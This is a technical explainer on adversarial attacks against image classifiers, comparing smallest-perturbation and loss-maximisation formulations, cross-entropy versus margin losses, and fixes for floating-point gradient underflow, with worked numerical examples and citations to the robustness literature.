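# Maximising Loss and Finding the Smallest Perturbation That Changes a Classifier's Label

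## The exact problem and its usual replacement

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers construct these inputs with algorithms called adversarial attacks, both to study how classifiers fail and to measure their robustness, meaning how much an input can be altered before the label changes. A weak attack can miss an alteration that would change the label, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

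The obvious thing to measure is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the label. Most attacks instead fix a limit on the size of the alteration and, within that limit, increase a loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. The two computations are closely related, and under the right conditions one gives the exact answer to the other, but practical attacks rarely meet those conditions.

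### Logits, losses and norms

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, its logit zᵢ, and the highest logit sets the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the true class's probability. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

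The margin m is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. The classifier is right when m is negative. A flip, meaning a change of the predicted label away from the true one, occurs exactly when m ≥ 0, since a tie between the true class and a wrong class counts as a flip. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention.

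A perturbation δ is the change that an attack adds to an input x, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two can differ a lot for the same perturbation. For example, shifting every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Most work on attacks uses one of these norms, although neither perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

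In a small example, inputs have two coordinates and the three classes have logits z₁ = 3x₁, z₂ = 4x₂ and z₃ = 0. The input x = (0.6, 0.1) has true class 1. The table shows this input as its first coordinate falls and its second rises by the same amount.

| ℓ∞ size of δ | x + δ | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Margin | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.71 | 0.34 | −1.4 | no |
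| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.5, 0.8, 0 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.7 | no |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.2, 1.2, 0 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0 | yes (tie) |
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.9, 1.6, 0 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 0.7 | yes |

No other direction raises the margin faster for a given ℓ∞ size, so the smallest flipping perturbation in that norm has size 0.2. In ℓ2 the best direction is slightly different. The margin between classes 2 and 1 is 4x₂ − 3x₁, which rises fastest along (−3, 4), by 5 per unit of length. Raising it by the required 1.4 takes a perturbation of length 0.28, which moves the input to (0.432, 0.324). Class 3 doesn't affect the result here, because it would overtake class 1 only after x₁ had fallen to zero.

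### The smallest perturbation

For a general classifier the exact problem reads:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≥ 0

with the side condition that x + δ is still a valid input, for instance an image whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The size of the solution is the smallest flipping distance, r. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has r = 0.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy at a size ε as the share of test inputs whose smallest flipping distance r exceeds ε. Knowing r for every test input in a given norm would therefore give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in that norm. An attack finds a perturbation that flips the label, but its size is only an upper bound on r, so a curve drawn from attack results lies on or above the true one.

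Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the original problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They sought the perturbation of least ℓ2 size that moves an image to a chosen wrong label, with pixel values confined to [0, 1]. Solving that for each wrong label and keeping the closest result gives r. They considered exact computation hard in general, so they replaced the label constraint with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss on the chosen label, and tuned the weight by line search. They noted that this would give the exact answer for convex losses, but neural networks are not convex in general, so the result is an approximation. Their abstract, however, describes the same perturbations as the product of "maximizing the network's prediction error", so the paper already conflated the two problems.

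Modern networks have thousands of input coordinates, and the practical way to search so large a space is to follow a gradient, which measures how the output changes when each coordinate moves slightly. The label's gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary between classes, where the label jumps and has no gradient. In the table, the label stays at class 1 from (0.6, 0.1) until the tie at (0.4, 0.3), so its gradient at (0.6, 0.1) is the same as it would be for an input that no perturbation could flip. The margin's gradient at that point is (−3, 4), which leads towards the boundary even from a distance. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives the label's discontinuity as the reason why the field works with surrogate losses, which are functions with usable gradients that stand in for the yes-or-no question. Carlini and Wagner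 kept the smallest-distance problem but replaced the label constraint for a similar reason, calling it "highly non-linear".

### Maximising a loss instead

The usual replacement swaps the roles of size and success. Size becomes a constraint and a loss becomes the objective:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true label, L is usually cross-entropy, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation size allowed. All perturbations within the budget make up the norm ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls the two problems the "min-radius form" and the "max-loss form". *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) derives both from a single problem with two competing aims, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification,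 while a fixed-budget attack tries to maximise the loss within the budget.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the exact problem because they wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, and the optimiser from the 2013 work was too slow to run inside a training loop. They fixed an ℓ∞ budget ε, approximated the loss by a linear function around the input, and took the single step that maximises that function within the budget. They justified the budget by noting that an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of its range. A classifier should therefore ignore changes too small for the sensor to record, and ε can stand for that threshold. The method was never meant to find r, and Carlini and Wagner describe it as designed for speed rather than for minimal perturbations.

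In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made loss maximisation the general definition of an attack. They train a network by choosing the parameters that minimise the highest loss within the ball of allowed perturbations, and they call finding that highest loss "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network". Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues give the intuition in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. Training lowers the loss to raise accuracy, so raising the loss should lower accuracy.

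If the largest cross-entropy anywhere in the ball is below log 2, about 0.69, then the true class has more than half of the probability at every point in the ball, so no perturbation within it changes the label. This implication is useful for training, and Mądry and colleagues rely on it when they write that a small adversarial loss guarantees robustness. An attacker needs to infer a label change from a high loss, and with three or more classes that inference does not hold in general.

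### What a fixed budget preserves

Fixing ε need not discard the smallest distance, r. Let M(ε) be the largest margin that any perturbation of size at most ε can reach. Then r ≤ ε exactly when M(ε) ≥ 0.

The proof has two parts. If r ≤ ε, the smallest flipping perturbation lies in the ball and has a margin of at least zero, so the largest margin in the ball, M(ε), is also at least zero. Conversely, if M(ε) ≥ 0, the perturbation that attains this margin is a flip of size at most ε, so r ≤ ε. The proof assumes that the logits vary continuously with the input, which ensures that a largest margin exists, and that ties count as flips. If only strictly positive margins counted as flips, the example above would have flipping perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.21, 0.201 and so on, but no smallest one.

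Robey and colleagues prove essentially the same statement for any classifier, linear or not, though they count a tie as correct. If a perturbation maximises the margin over the ball and over the wrong classes, then either it is an adversarial example or the ball contains none. Maximising the margin therefore solves the original problem, provided that the maximisation is exact.

Since a larger ball contains every smaller one, M(ε) never falls as ε grows, and this allows a search by bisection. Start with a budget known to contain a flip, test half of it, and keep whichever half of the interval still brackets r. In the example M(ε) = −1.4 + 7ε in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose that a flip is known at 0.5:

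- At ε = 0.25 the largest margin is 0.35, so r is at most 0.25.
- At 0.125 it is −0.525, so r is larger than 0.125.
- At 0.1875 it is −0.0875, so r is larger than 0.1875.
- At 0.21875 it is 0.131, and at 0.203125 it is 0.022, so r is at most 0.203125.

Five maximisations have narrowed the range for r, whose true value is 0.2, to between 0.1875 and 0.2031. Ten more would narrow it about a thousandfold. So a fixed-budget attack that solved each margin maximisation globally would also solve the smallest-distance problem, with a modest multiple of the computation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses this link to restate the smallest-distance problem as a search for the smallest ε whose ball contains a perturbation that changes the label. Its algorithm adjusts ε and δ in turn.

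With an imperfect maximiser, the lower end of the bisection interval is less reliable than the upper end, because it depends on the maximiser's failure to find a flip rather than on an actual flip that anyone can check by running the classifier. If the maximiser misses a flip at 0.25, bisection takes r to be larger than 0.25 and never tests smaller values. Le and colleagues use bisection more safely, to refine misclassified inputs that their attack has already found.

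### Three gaps

Between the exact problem and a typical attack, then, stand three separate substitutions, and each can go wrong without the others.

The *budget gap* arises when a test at one chosen ε replaces the search for the smallest distance. In the example, a perfect maximiser at ε = 0.3 returns (−0.3, 0.3), which changes the label but is 50% larger than necessary. An input with r = 0.01 would give the same result. Better optimisation cannot help, because a single yes or no at 0.3 does not reveal the distance; finding it requires tests at other budgets. The lost information may not matter when a specification dictates ε, as in the sensor argument. It matters more when ε is a convention and the aim is to compare models, because the robustness curves of two models can cross, as Scionis and colleagues point out.

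Replacing the label with a loss can create an *objective gap*. Robey and colleagues show that a classifier can correctly label the input with the highest cross-entropy in the entire ball while mislabelling another input in the same ball. The margin has no such gap. Cross-entropy also has none when there are only two classes, because it then equals log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin, so it rises with the margin. The two losses also happen to agree in the three-class example, where the same corner maximises both within each ℓ∞ ball in the table.

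The *solver gap* arises when an attack uses local search instead of finding the global optimum. A network's loss is not a concave function of its input, so a gradient attack can stop at a local maximum well below the global one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from two standard datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as strong evidence that the maximisation is tractable in practice, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. Liang and colleagues report that direct maximisation often gives sub-optimal solutions and may make robustness estimates too optimistic. The clustering is evidence for tractability, but it covers only the maxima that one kind of search reaches. It is also a clustering of cross-entropy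 values, and points with similar cross-entropy can receive different labels. Computing the global optimum would settle the matter, but exact methods work only in small cases.

The objective gap and the solver gap both make attacks overestimate robustness by missing flips. Neither gap can produce a false flip, because a single run of the classifier can check any claimed flip. A flip of size 0.2 therefore proves that r ≤ 0.2, however crude the attack. A failed search at ε = 0.2 may mean that r is larger than 0.2, that maximising the loss led away from a flip, or that the solver stopped early. Minimum-norm attacks remove only the budget gap, because they also use surrogate losses and local solvers. Extra steps or restarts address only the solver gap. If the input with the highest cross-entropy in the ball is still classified correctly, a better solver just finds that input more reliably.

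## Where a higher loss does not mean a changed label

Suppose an attacker can always find the input with the highest cross-entropy in the norm ball. With two classes, that input has a changed label whenever any input in the ball does. With three or more classes, it may keep its label even though another input in the ball has a changed one. This can happen even for a linear classifier with two input coordinates.

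### Two classes

The difference between two linear logits is itself linear. A two-class linear classifier therefore has the margin m(x) = w·x + b, for some weight vector w and number b, and a perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖δ‖∞ and w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ℓ2 version also goes by the name of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

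Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the margin cannot exceed m(x) + ε‖w‖₁. The perturbation ε·sign(w) reaches this value, because it moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The same inequality also gives the smallest flip. A flip needs w·δ ≥ −m(x), so its ℓ∞ size must be at least

r = −m(x) / ‖w‖₁

and r·sign(w) is a flip of exactly this size. In ℓ2, the unit vector w/‖w‖₂ takes the place of sign(w), and ‖w‖₂ takes the place of ‖w‖₁.

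*Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) compares the two ℓ∞ solutions, which point in the same direction and differ only in length. The minimum-distance formula determines the length, while the maximum-loss formula requires the attacker to choose it. In the earlier example, shrinking the maximum-loss solution (−0.3, 0.3) until the margin reaches zero gives the smallest perturbation that changes the label, (−0.2, 0.2). This method can fail when pixel values are limited, because a pixel that reaches 0 or 1 has to stop while the others keep changing.

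For a nonlinear model the two solutions may point in different directions, but with two classes they still agree on whether a flip exists. If y is the true class and k the other one, the probability of the true class is

p_y = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_y) + exp(z_k)) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

so the cross-entropy is log(1 + eᵐ). *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (2023) derives the same identity for classifiers that output a single score and use the labels −1 and +1. Whichever perturbation has the highest cross-entropy in the ball therefore also has the highest margin there, and it is a flip whenever the ball contains one. The value of the loss is just as informative as its location, because cross-entropy equals log 2 exactly where the two classes tie. None of this depends on the shape of the network, only on the solver being perfect.

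### More than two classes

With K classes, cross-entropy becomes

log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong classes. Its largest term is eᵐ, which belongs to the strongest wrong class. The other terms are positive and no larger than eᵐ, so the whole sum lies between eᵐ and (K − 1)eᵐ. Hence

log(1 + eᵐ) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)eᵐ)

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call the logarithm of the sum the soft logit margin, s. They prove that s exceeds the ordinary margin, m, by at most log(K − 1), and that the gradient of s points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is log(1 + eˢ) for any number of classes, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy is always maximising s. With two classes, s equals m. With more, s also grows when weaker wrong classes gain on the true class, while m depends only on the strongest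 wrong class.

If an input is flipped, m ≥ 0 and the bounds put its cross-entropy at or above log 2, so a loss below log 2 rules out a flip. If it is not flipped, m < 0 and its cross-entropy is below log K, so a loss of log K or more guarantees a flip. An input whose loss lies between these two thresholds may or may not be flipped.

The undecided interval runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for K = 10, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for K = 1000. In this interval, the true class has a probability between 1/2 and 1/K. If its probability is 1/K or less, at least one other class must have an equal or higher probability.

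Le and colleagues derive the same two limits for a theorem about ranking models, and their constructions show that neither limit can be tightened. The loss of an unflipped input can come arbitrarily close to log K when all the logits are nearly equal and the true class is just ahead. The loss of a flipped input can come arbitrarily close to log 2 when one wrong class ties with the true class and the rest have almost no probability. Between these limits, inputs with the same loss can have very different margins. With 1000 classes and a cross-entropy of 2, the margin can range from about −5.05, when all 999 wrong classes are equally likely, to nearly 1.85, when one of them has almost all of the remaining probability.

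These thresholds apply to single inputs, but they also limit when a perfect solver can miss a flip. If the highest cross-entropy in the ball is log K or more, the maximiser is a flip, and if it is below log 2, the ball contains no flip. The solver can therefore miss a flip only when the highest cross-entropy is in the undecided interval.

By the lower bound, an input with a margin of log(K − 1) or more has a cross-entropy of at least log K, so if the ball contains one, the maximiser must also be a flip. A perfect cross-entropy solver can therefore miss flips only if all of them have margins below log(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

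### A classifier on which the perfect solver fails

Robey and colleagues construct a linear classifier with three classes and two input coordinates. Its logits are

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The input is (0, −1) and the true class is 1, so the logits start at 1, 0 and 0. After a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) they are 1 − δ₂, −δ₁ and δ₁. The stronger wrong class has the logit |δ₁|, which gives the margin

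m = |δ₁| + δ₂ − 1

A flip therefore needs |δ₁| + δ₂ ≥ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |δ₁| + δ₂ is at most √2 times the ℓ2 size of δ, so the smallest perturbation that flips the label has size 1/√2, or about 0.707. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) are flips of this size. The highest margin within a budget ε is √2·ε − 1.

Cross-entropy after the perturbation is

log(1 + (e^δ₁ + e^−δ₁)·e^(δ₂ − 1))

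Raising δ₂ always raises this loss, so the maximiser lies on the edge of the ball, where δ₂ = √(ε² − δ₁²). The sign of δ₁ makes no difference to the loss, so let δ₁ = a ≥ 0. What remains is to maximise the soft margin along the edge:

s(a) = log(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) + √(ε² − a²) − 1

Robey and colleagues find the maximum for ε = 0.8 by inspecting a plot, which puts it at a = 0. A short calculation proves this and covers other budgets as well. The slope of s is

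tanh(a) − a/√(ε² − a²)

For a > 0, tanh(a) is less than a. The square root is at most ε, so for any budget up to 1 the second term is at least a. The slope is therefore negative for every a > 0, so a = 0 is the unique maximum. The cross-entropy maximiser is (0, ε), with a margin of ε − 1.

At ε = 0.8 this gives the perturbation (0, 0.8), logits of 0.2, 0 and 0, and a cross-entropy of 0.970. The label does not change, because class 1 still has the highest logit. The perturbation (0.566, 0.566) has the same size and a lower cross-entropy, 0.920, but its logits are 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566, so the label changes to class 3. The true class, class 1, has a slightly higher probability under this second perturbation than under the first, 0.40 against 0.38. The label still changes because class 3 now has a probability of 0.45, whereas under the first perturbation the two wrong classes had only 0.31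 each.

The table compares the two maximisers at several budgets. Where two perturbations tie for the highest margin, it gives the one with positive δ₁.

| Budget ε | Highest cross-entropy at | Cross-entropy there | Margin there | Highest margin at | Cross-entropy there | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0.850 | −0.400 | (0.424, 0.424) | 0.801 | −0.151 |
| 0.707 | (0, 0.707) | 0.913 | −0.293 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.862 | 0 |
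| 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.970 | −0.200 | (0.566, 0.566) | 0.920 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 1.033 | −0.100 | (0.636, 0.636) | 0.986 | 0.273 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1.099 | 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.058 | 0.414 |

The failure occurs at every budget from 0.707 up to, but not including, 1. At ε = 1 the maximiser produces a three-way tie, which counts as a flip, and its cross-entropy is exactly log 3. Any larger ball contains inputs with a cross-entropy above log 3, the upper threshold, so the maximiser must flip the label. An evaluator who used this perfect solver to find the smallest successful budget would report 1 instead of 0.707, an overestimate of 41%.

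The maximised loss also doesn't show where flips first appear. It passes log 2 at a budget of 0.307, but the ball contains no flips until the budget is between 0.70 and 0.71. Over that interval, the loss rises only from 0.909 to 0.915.

The cause is the symmetry between the two wrong classes. Moving δ₁ away from zero raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount. Near δ₁ = 0 these changes almost cancel in the sum inside cross-entropy, but the margin rises by the full increase in the larger wrong logit. Moving δ₂ lowers the true logit, which raises both wrong classes relative to the true one. Maximising cross-entropy therefore puts the whole perturbation into δ₂, whereas the smallest perturbation that changes the label is split evenly between δ₁ and δ₂.

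Robey and colleagues built this case by hand, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. Whether a cross-entropy attack succeeds also depends on the size of the logits, so it can differ between two classifiers that assign the same label to every input. Multiplying all three logits by 10 leaves every label, and therefore the smallest flipping distance, unchanged, but it multiplies the margins by 10. The highest margin at ε = 0.8 becomes 1.31, which is more than log(K − 1) = 0.69, so the cross-entropy maximiser must now flip the label. With these larger logits, the perfect solver can fail only at budgets between 0.707 and 0.756.

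### Maximising an upper bound

Robey and colleagues explain the problem through the different roles of a loss in training and in an attack. The classification error of an input is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Training replaces this error with a loss that is never smaller than it, such as cross-entropy. Lowering the loss far enough then forces the error down as well, which is why the substitution is safe for whoever trains the model. An attacker raises the same upper bound, and raising a bound does not raise the quantity beneath it. If δ* maximises the loss, all that follows is

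error at x + δ* ≤ highest loss in the ball

and this holds trivially when the error is 0.

Cross-entropy with natural logarithms must be divided by log 2 to be an upper bound on the error, since an input whose label has flipped counts as an error of 1 but can have a loss of only 0.70. The division doesn't change which perturbation maximises the loss, so it doesn't affect the argument.

The inequality alone gives the attacker no guarantee, but maximising an upper bound on the error can still work. Two-class cross-entropy divided by log 2 is such a bound, and maximising it finds a label change whenever an allowed perturbation can cause one, because every flipped input has a higher loss than every unflipped one. Any loss with this property is safe to maximise. With three or more classes, the cross-entropy losses of flipped and unflipped inputs overlap between log 2 and log K, so the attacker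 loses the guarantee.

Robey and colleagues also write that the highest loss "can be arbitrarily large" while the error is zero. This is possible for a general upper bound on the error, but not for cross-entropy with a fixed number of classes K, because an input whose label has not changed always has a loss below log K. With ten classes, that limit is about 2.30.

Their own illustration lets the number of classes, K, grow. It compares two lists of class probabilities, with the first class as the true one. In the first list, every class has a probability close to 1/K and the true class is slightly ahead. In the second, two classes have almost all of the probability and the true class is slightly behind. With 1000 classes, the true class might have a probability of 0.0011 in the first list, against 0.0009 for one rival and 0.001 for each of the others. The predicted label is then correct, with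 a cross-entropy of 6.81. In the second list, the true class might have 0.4999 and its rival 0.5001, so the predicted label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.69. An attacker choosing between the two by cross-entropy would pick the first, which leaves the label unchanged. As K increases and the leading class's margin shrinks in both lists, the first loss grows without limit while the second stays near log 2.

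The illustration does not specify a classifier or a norm ball, so it does not show whether one ball could contain inputs that produce both outputs but no label-changing input with a higher loss than the one shown. The three-class linear example shows that such failures can occur, though with a much smaller difference in loss.

### Maximising the margin

The margin satisfies the ordering condition by definition, which is why maximising it exactly either finds a flip or rules one out. Robey and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 1, in which the attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class j over the true class,

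z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

over every wrong class and every perturbation δ in the ball. They note that a similar earlier theorem by Gowal and colleagues covers only linear functions. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents the same proposition and proof in his doctoral thesis.

The attacker can split the joint maximisation into K − 1 separate ones, one for each wrong class, and keep the best result. In the three-class example, class 2 leads the true class by δ₂ − δ₁ − 1 and class 3 leads it by δ₂ + δ₁ − 1. Both expressions are linear, and at ε = 0.8 both have a maximum of 0.131, the first at (−0.566, 0.566) and the second at (0.566, 0.566). Since this maximum is positive, either search finds a perturbation that changes the label. Robey and colleagues base their BETA attack on this division by class.

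The guarantee depends on finding the global maximum for every wrong class, and the margin is not always the easier function to maximise. Suppose a linear classifier has one input coordinate, a budget of 1 and two wrong classes, A and B. A's score minus the true class's score is −0.4 + 0.3δ, and the same difference for B is −0.5 − 0.7δ. At δ = 0 the margin is −0.4 and comes from A, so its gradient points towards positive δ. An attacker who follows the gradient arrives at δ = 1, where the margin is −0.1 and no small step within the budget raises it. The label changes at δ = −1, where B's score exceeds the true class's by 0.2. Separate searches for A and B would find this change because each maximises a linear function.

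Cross-entropy does better than the margin here if the attacker runs only one search. Its gradient depends on both wrong classes, and at δ = 0 the steeper slope of B outweighs the small initial advantage of A. The gradient therefore points towards negative δ, and following it leads to the flip. So an objective can be worse for local search even if its global maximum always gives the right answer.

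In a neural network, each wrong class's lead over the true class is a non-concave function, so a search for a single wrong class can also stop too early. Splitting the problem by class prevents only the early stops caused by a change in the strongest wrong class during the search. When Ding and colleagues tried to train networks with the margin as the loss, its gradient jumped wherever the strongest wrong class changed, so they switched to cross-entropy to stabilise the training.

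## Choosing the loss to maximise

An exact solver could maximise the margin and find an input with a different label whenever the norm ball contains one. A gradient attack uses only the slope of its loss at the current point, so its success also depends on which points it reaches by following that slope. Most of the comparisons below use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step usually moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

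### Five losses and their gradients

The gradient of a loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. A positive weight on a class pushes the step towards raising that class's logit, and a negative weight towards lowering it.

Cross-entropy puts a weight of pᵢ on each wrong class i and p_y − 1 on the true class y. Its gradient is therefore

Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

with the sum running over the wrong classes. Each term is the direction in which one wrong class gains on the true class, and classes with a higher probability count for more. The logit margin, z_max − z_y, uses only the strongest wrong class, "max", with a weight of 1 on it and −1 on the true class.

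Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits ratio in 2020. It divides the margin by the distance between the largest and third-largest of all the logits:

(z_max − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio needs at least three classes. While the input is correctly classified, the ratio's gradient pushes the logit of the strongest wrong class up, the logit of the next strongest down, and usually the true logit down too. If those two wrong classes tie, the gradient with respect to the true logit is zero, because the ratio stays at −1 however far the true logit falls towards them.

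The probability margin is p_max − p_y, the same difference taken after softmax. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, proposed it and showed that its gradient is

p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_max ∇(log p_max)

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, and the second points towards only the most probable wrong class. The loss gives every other wrong class a weight of (p_y − p_max)pᵢ, which falls to zero as p_max approaches p_y. A search can therefore start with a mixture of directions and narrow towards the most probable wrong class near the boundary.

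With a targeted loss, the attacker picks one wrong class j in advance and increases its lead over the true class, z_j − z_y, even when another wrong class currently scores higher.

For the three-class example at the start, with logits 1.8, 0.4 and 0 and true class 1, the weights are as follows.

| Loss | Formula | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | −0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
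| Logit margin | z_max − z_y | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit ratio | (z_max − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | −0.12 | 0.56 | −0.43 |
| Probability margin | p_max − p_y | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Targeted at class 3 | z₃ − z_y | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Despite these differences, the first four losses produce the same signed step here, which lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the choice of loss matters only where it changes the sign of some coordinate's gradient or makes that gradient zero.

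The margin, the logit ratio and the probability margin are all zero or more exactly when the label has flipped. An exact maximiser of any of them would therefore find a flip if one existed, so the choice among the three affects only how well an inexact search works. Cross-entropy does not give this guarantee when there are three or more classes.

### When the classifier is very confident

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change any predicted label, but it changes the cross-entropy gradient. The table shows both gradients for the same example, with respect to the two input coordinates.

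| Multiplier | Probability of class 2 | Cross-entropy gradient | Margin gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | (−0.88, 0.70) | (−3, 4) |
| 10 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | (−2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 3.3 × 10⁻⁵) | (−30, 40) |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | (−4.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵⁹) | (−300, 400) |

A small gradient is harmless because a signed step uses only the signs. But with a multiplier of 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes are too small for single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores them as zero. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, and the attack stays where it started. The probability margin fails in the same way because it also depends on softmax, but the logit margin still works because it involves no exponentials.

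In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu showed that cross-entropy's gradient vanishes when the gap between the two largest logits is so large that e^(−gap) is smaller than the smallest positive number the floating-point format can hold. This takes a gap of about 16.6 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. Yu and Xu measured the gaps in three defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. In two of them no gap exceeded 10, but in the third, trained with neural level sets, most gaps were in the thousands. That third classifier labels 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.12%, while PGD with the logit margin reduced it to 40.07%.

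Their remedy, MIFPE, divides all the logits by the current gap before computing cross-entropy. The attack treats the gap as a constant when it takes the gradient, so each step uses the ordinary cross-entropy gradient of a classifier whose top two logits are 1 apart. All three rows of the table would therefore give the same direction, whatever the multiplier. On the neural-level-sets classifier, MIFPE reached 40.06%, practically the same as the margin loss.

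Yu and Xu also blame floating-point rounding for misses on classifiers with ordinary gaps, where nothing underflows. They argue that rounding distorts the gradient, especially near the boundary between classes. As evidence, they report that attacks worked best with the gap held near 1, where they calculate that the relative rounding error is smallest. But the same experiment gave a similar pattern in half, single and double precision, and changing the precision barely altered the accuracy under ordinary PGD. Double precision rounds about 500 million times more finely than single precision, so switching to it should have removed most of the misses if rounding caused them.

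A likelier explanation is that dividing by the gap changes the direction of the exact gradient. In the table, the ratio of the cross-entropy gradient's two components goes from −1.25 at a multiplier of 1 to −0.76 at 10, close to the margin's −0.75. The larger the logits, the more the gradient concentrates on the strongest wrong class instead of spreading over all the wrong classes. Rescaling resets how concentrated it is at every step.

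The classifier that Robey and colleagues built to defeat cross-entropy shows the effect without any rounding at all. At a budget of 0.8 its unflipped cross-entropy maximiser, (0, 0.8), has logits of 0.2, 0 and 0, which MIFPE would multiply by 5. Along the edge of the ball, the slope of the rescaled loss has the sign of

tanh(5δ₁) − δ₁/√(0.64 − δ₁²)

which is positive for small positive δ₁. A search that starts slightly to one side of the old maximum therefore moves away from it and reaches a flip. Yu and Xu report something similar on real images. Where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, cross-entropy brought the true class's lead close to zero within a few steps and then left it slightly positive for the rest of the run. They put this down to rounding, but it is also how a search would behave if the highest cross-entropy lay at an unflipped input.

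A follow-up paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a calculated one. It treats four cases separately, depending on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has already succeeded. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the paper assumes a rounding error of fixed size and looks for the scale that maximises the main part of the gradient relative to that error. For a rescaled gap t, this means maximising t(1 − p), where p is the true class's probability after rescaling. With two classes, the expression is t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so the attack recalculates it before each step.

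The refinement changes little in practice. Across the models that Yu and colleagues tested, the calculated scale lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points more than the fixed scale did, and it was slightly less effective on both ImageNet models. Some of these differences are smaller than those between experimental set-ups. On one CIFAR-100 model, accuracy under the original MIFPE is 24.91% in the 2023 paper and 25.24% in the 2025 paper, which used a different schedule of step sizes.

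### One run per wrong class

Rescaling the loss does not help when the search starts out towards the wrong target class. To address this, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. This version of PGD targets a different incorrect class at each restart, raising that class's score relative to the true class's, until it has targeted every incorrect class.

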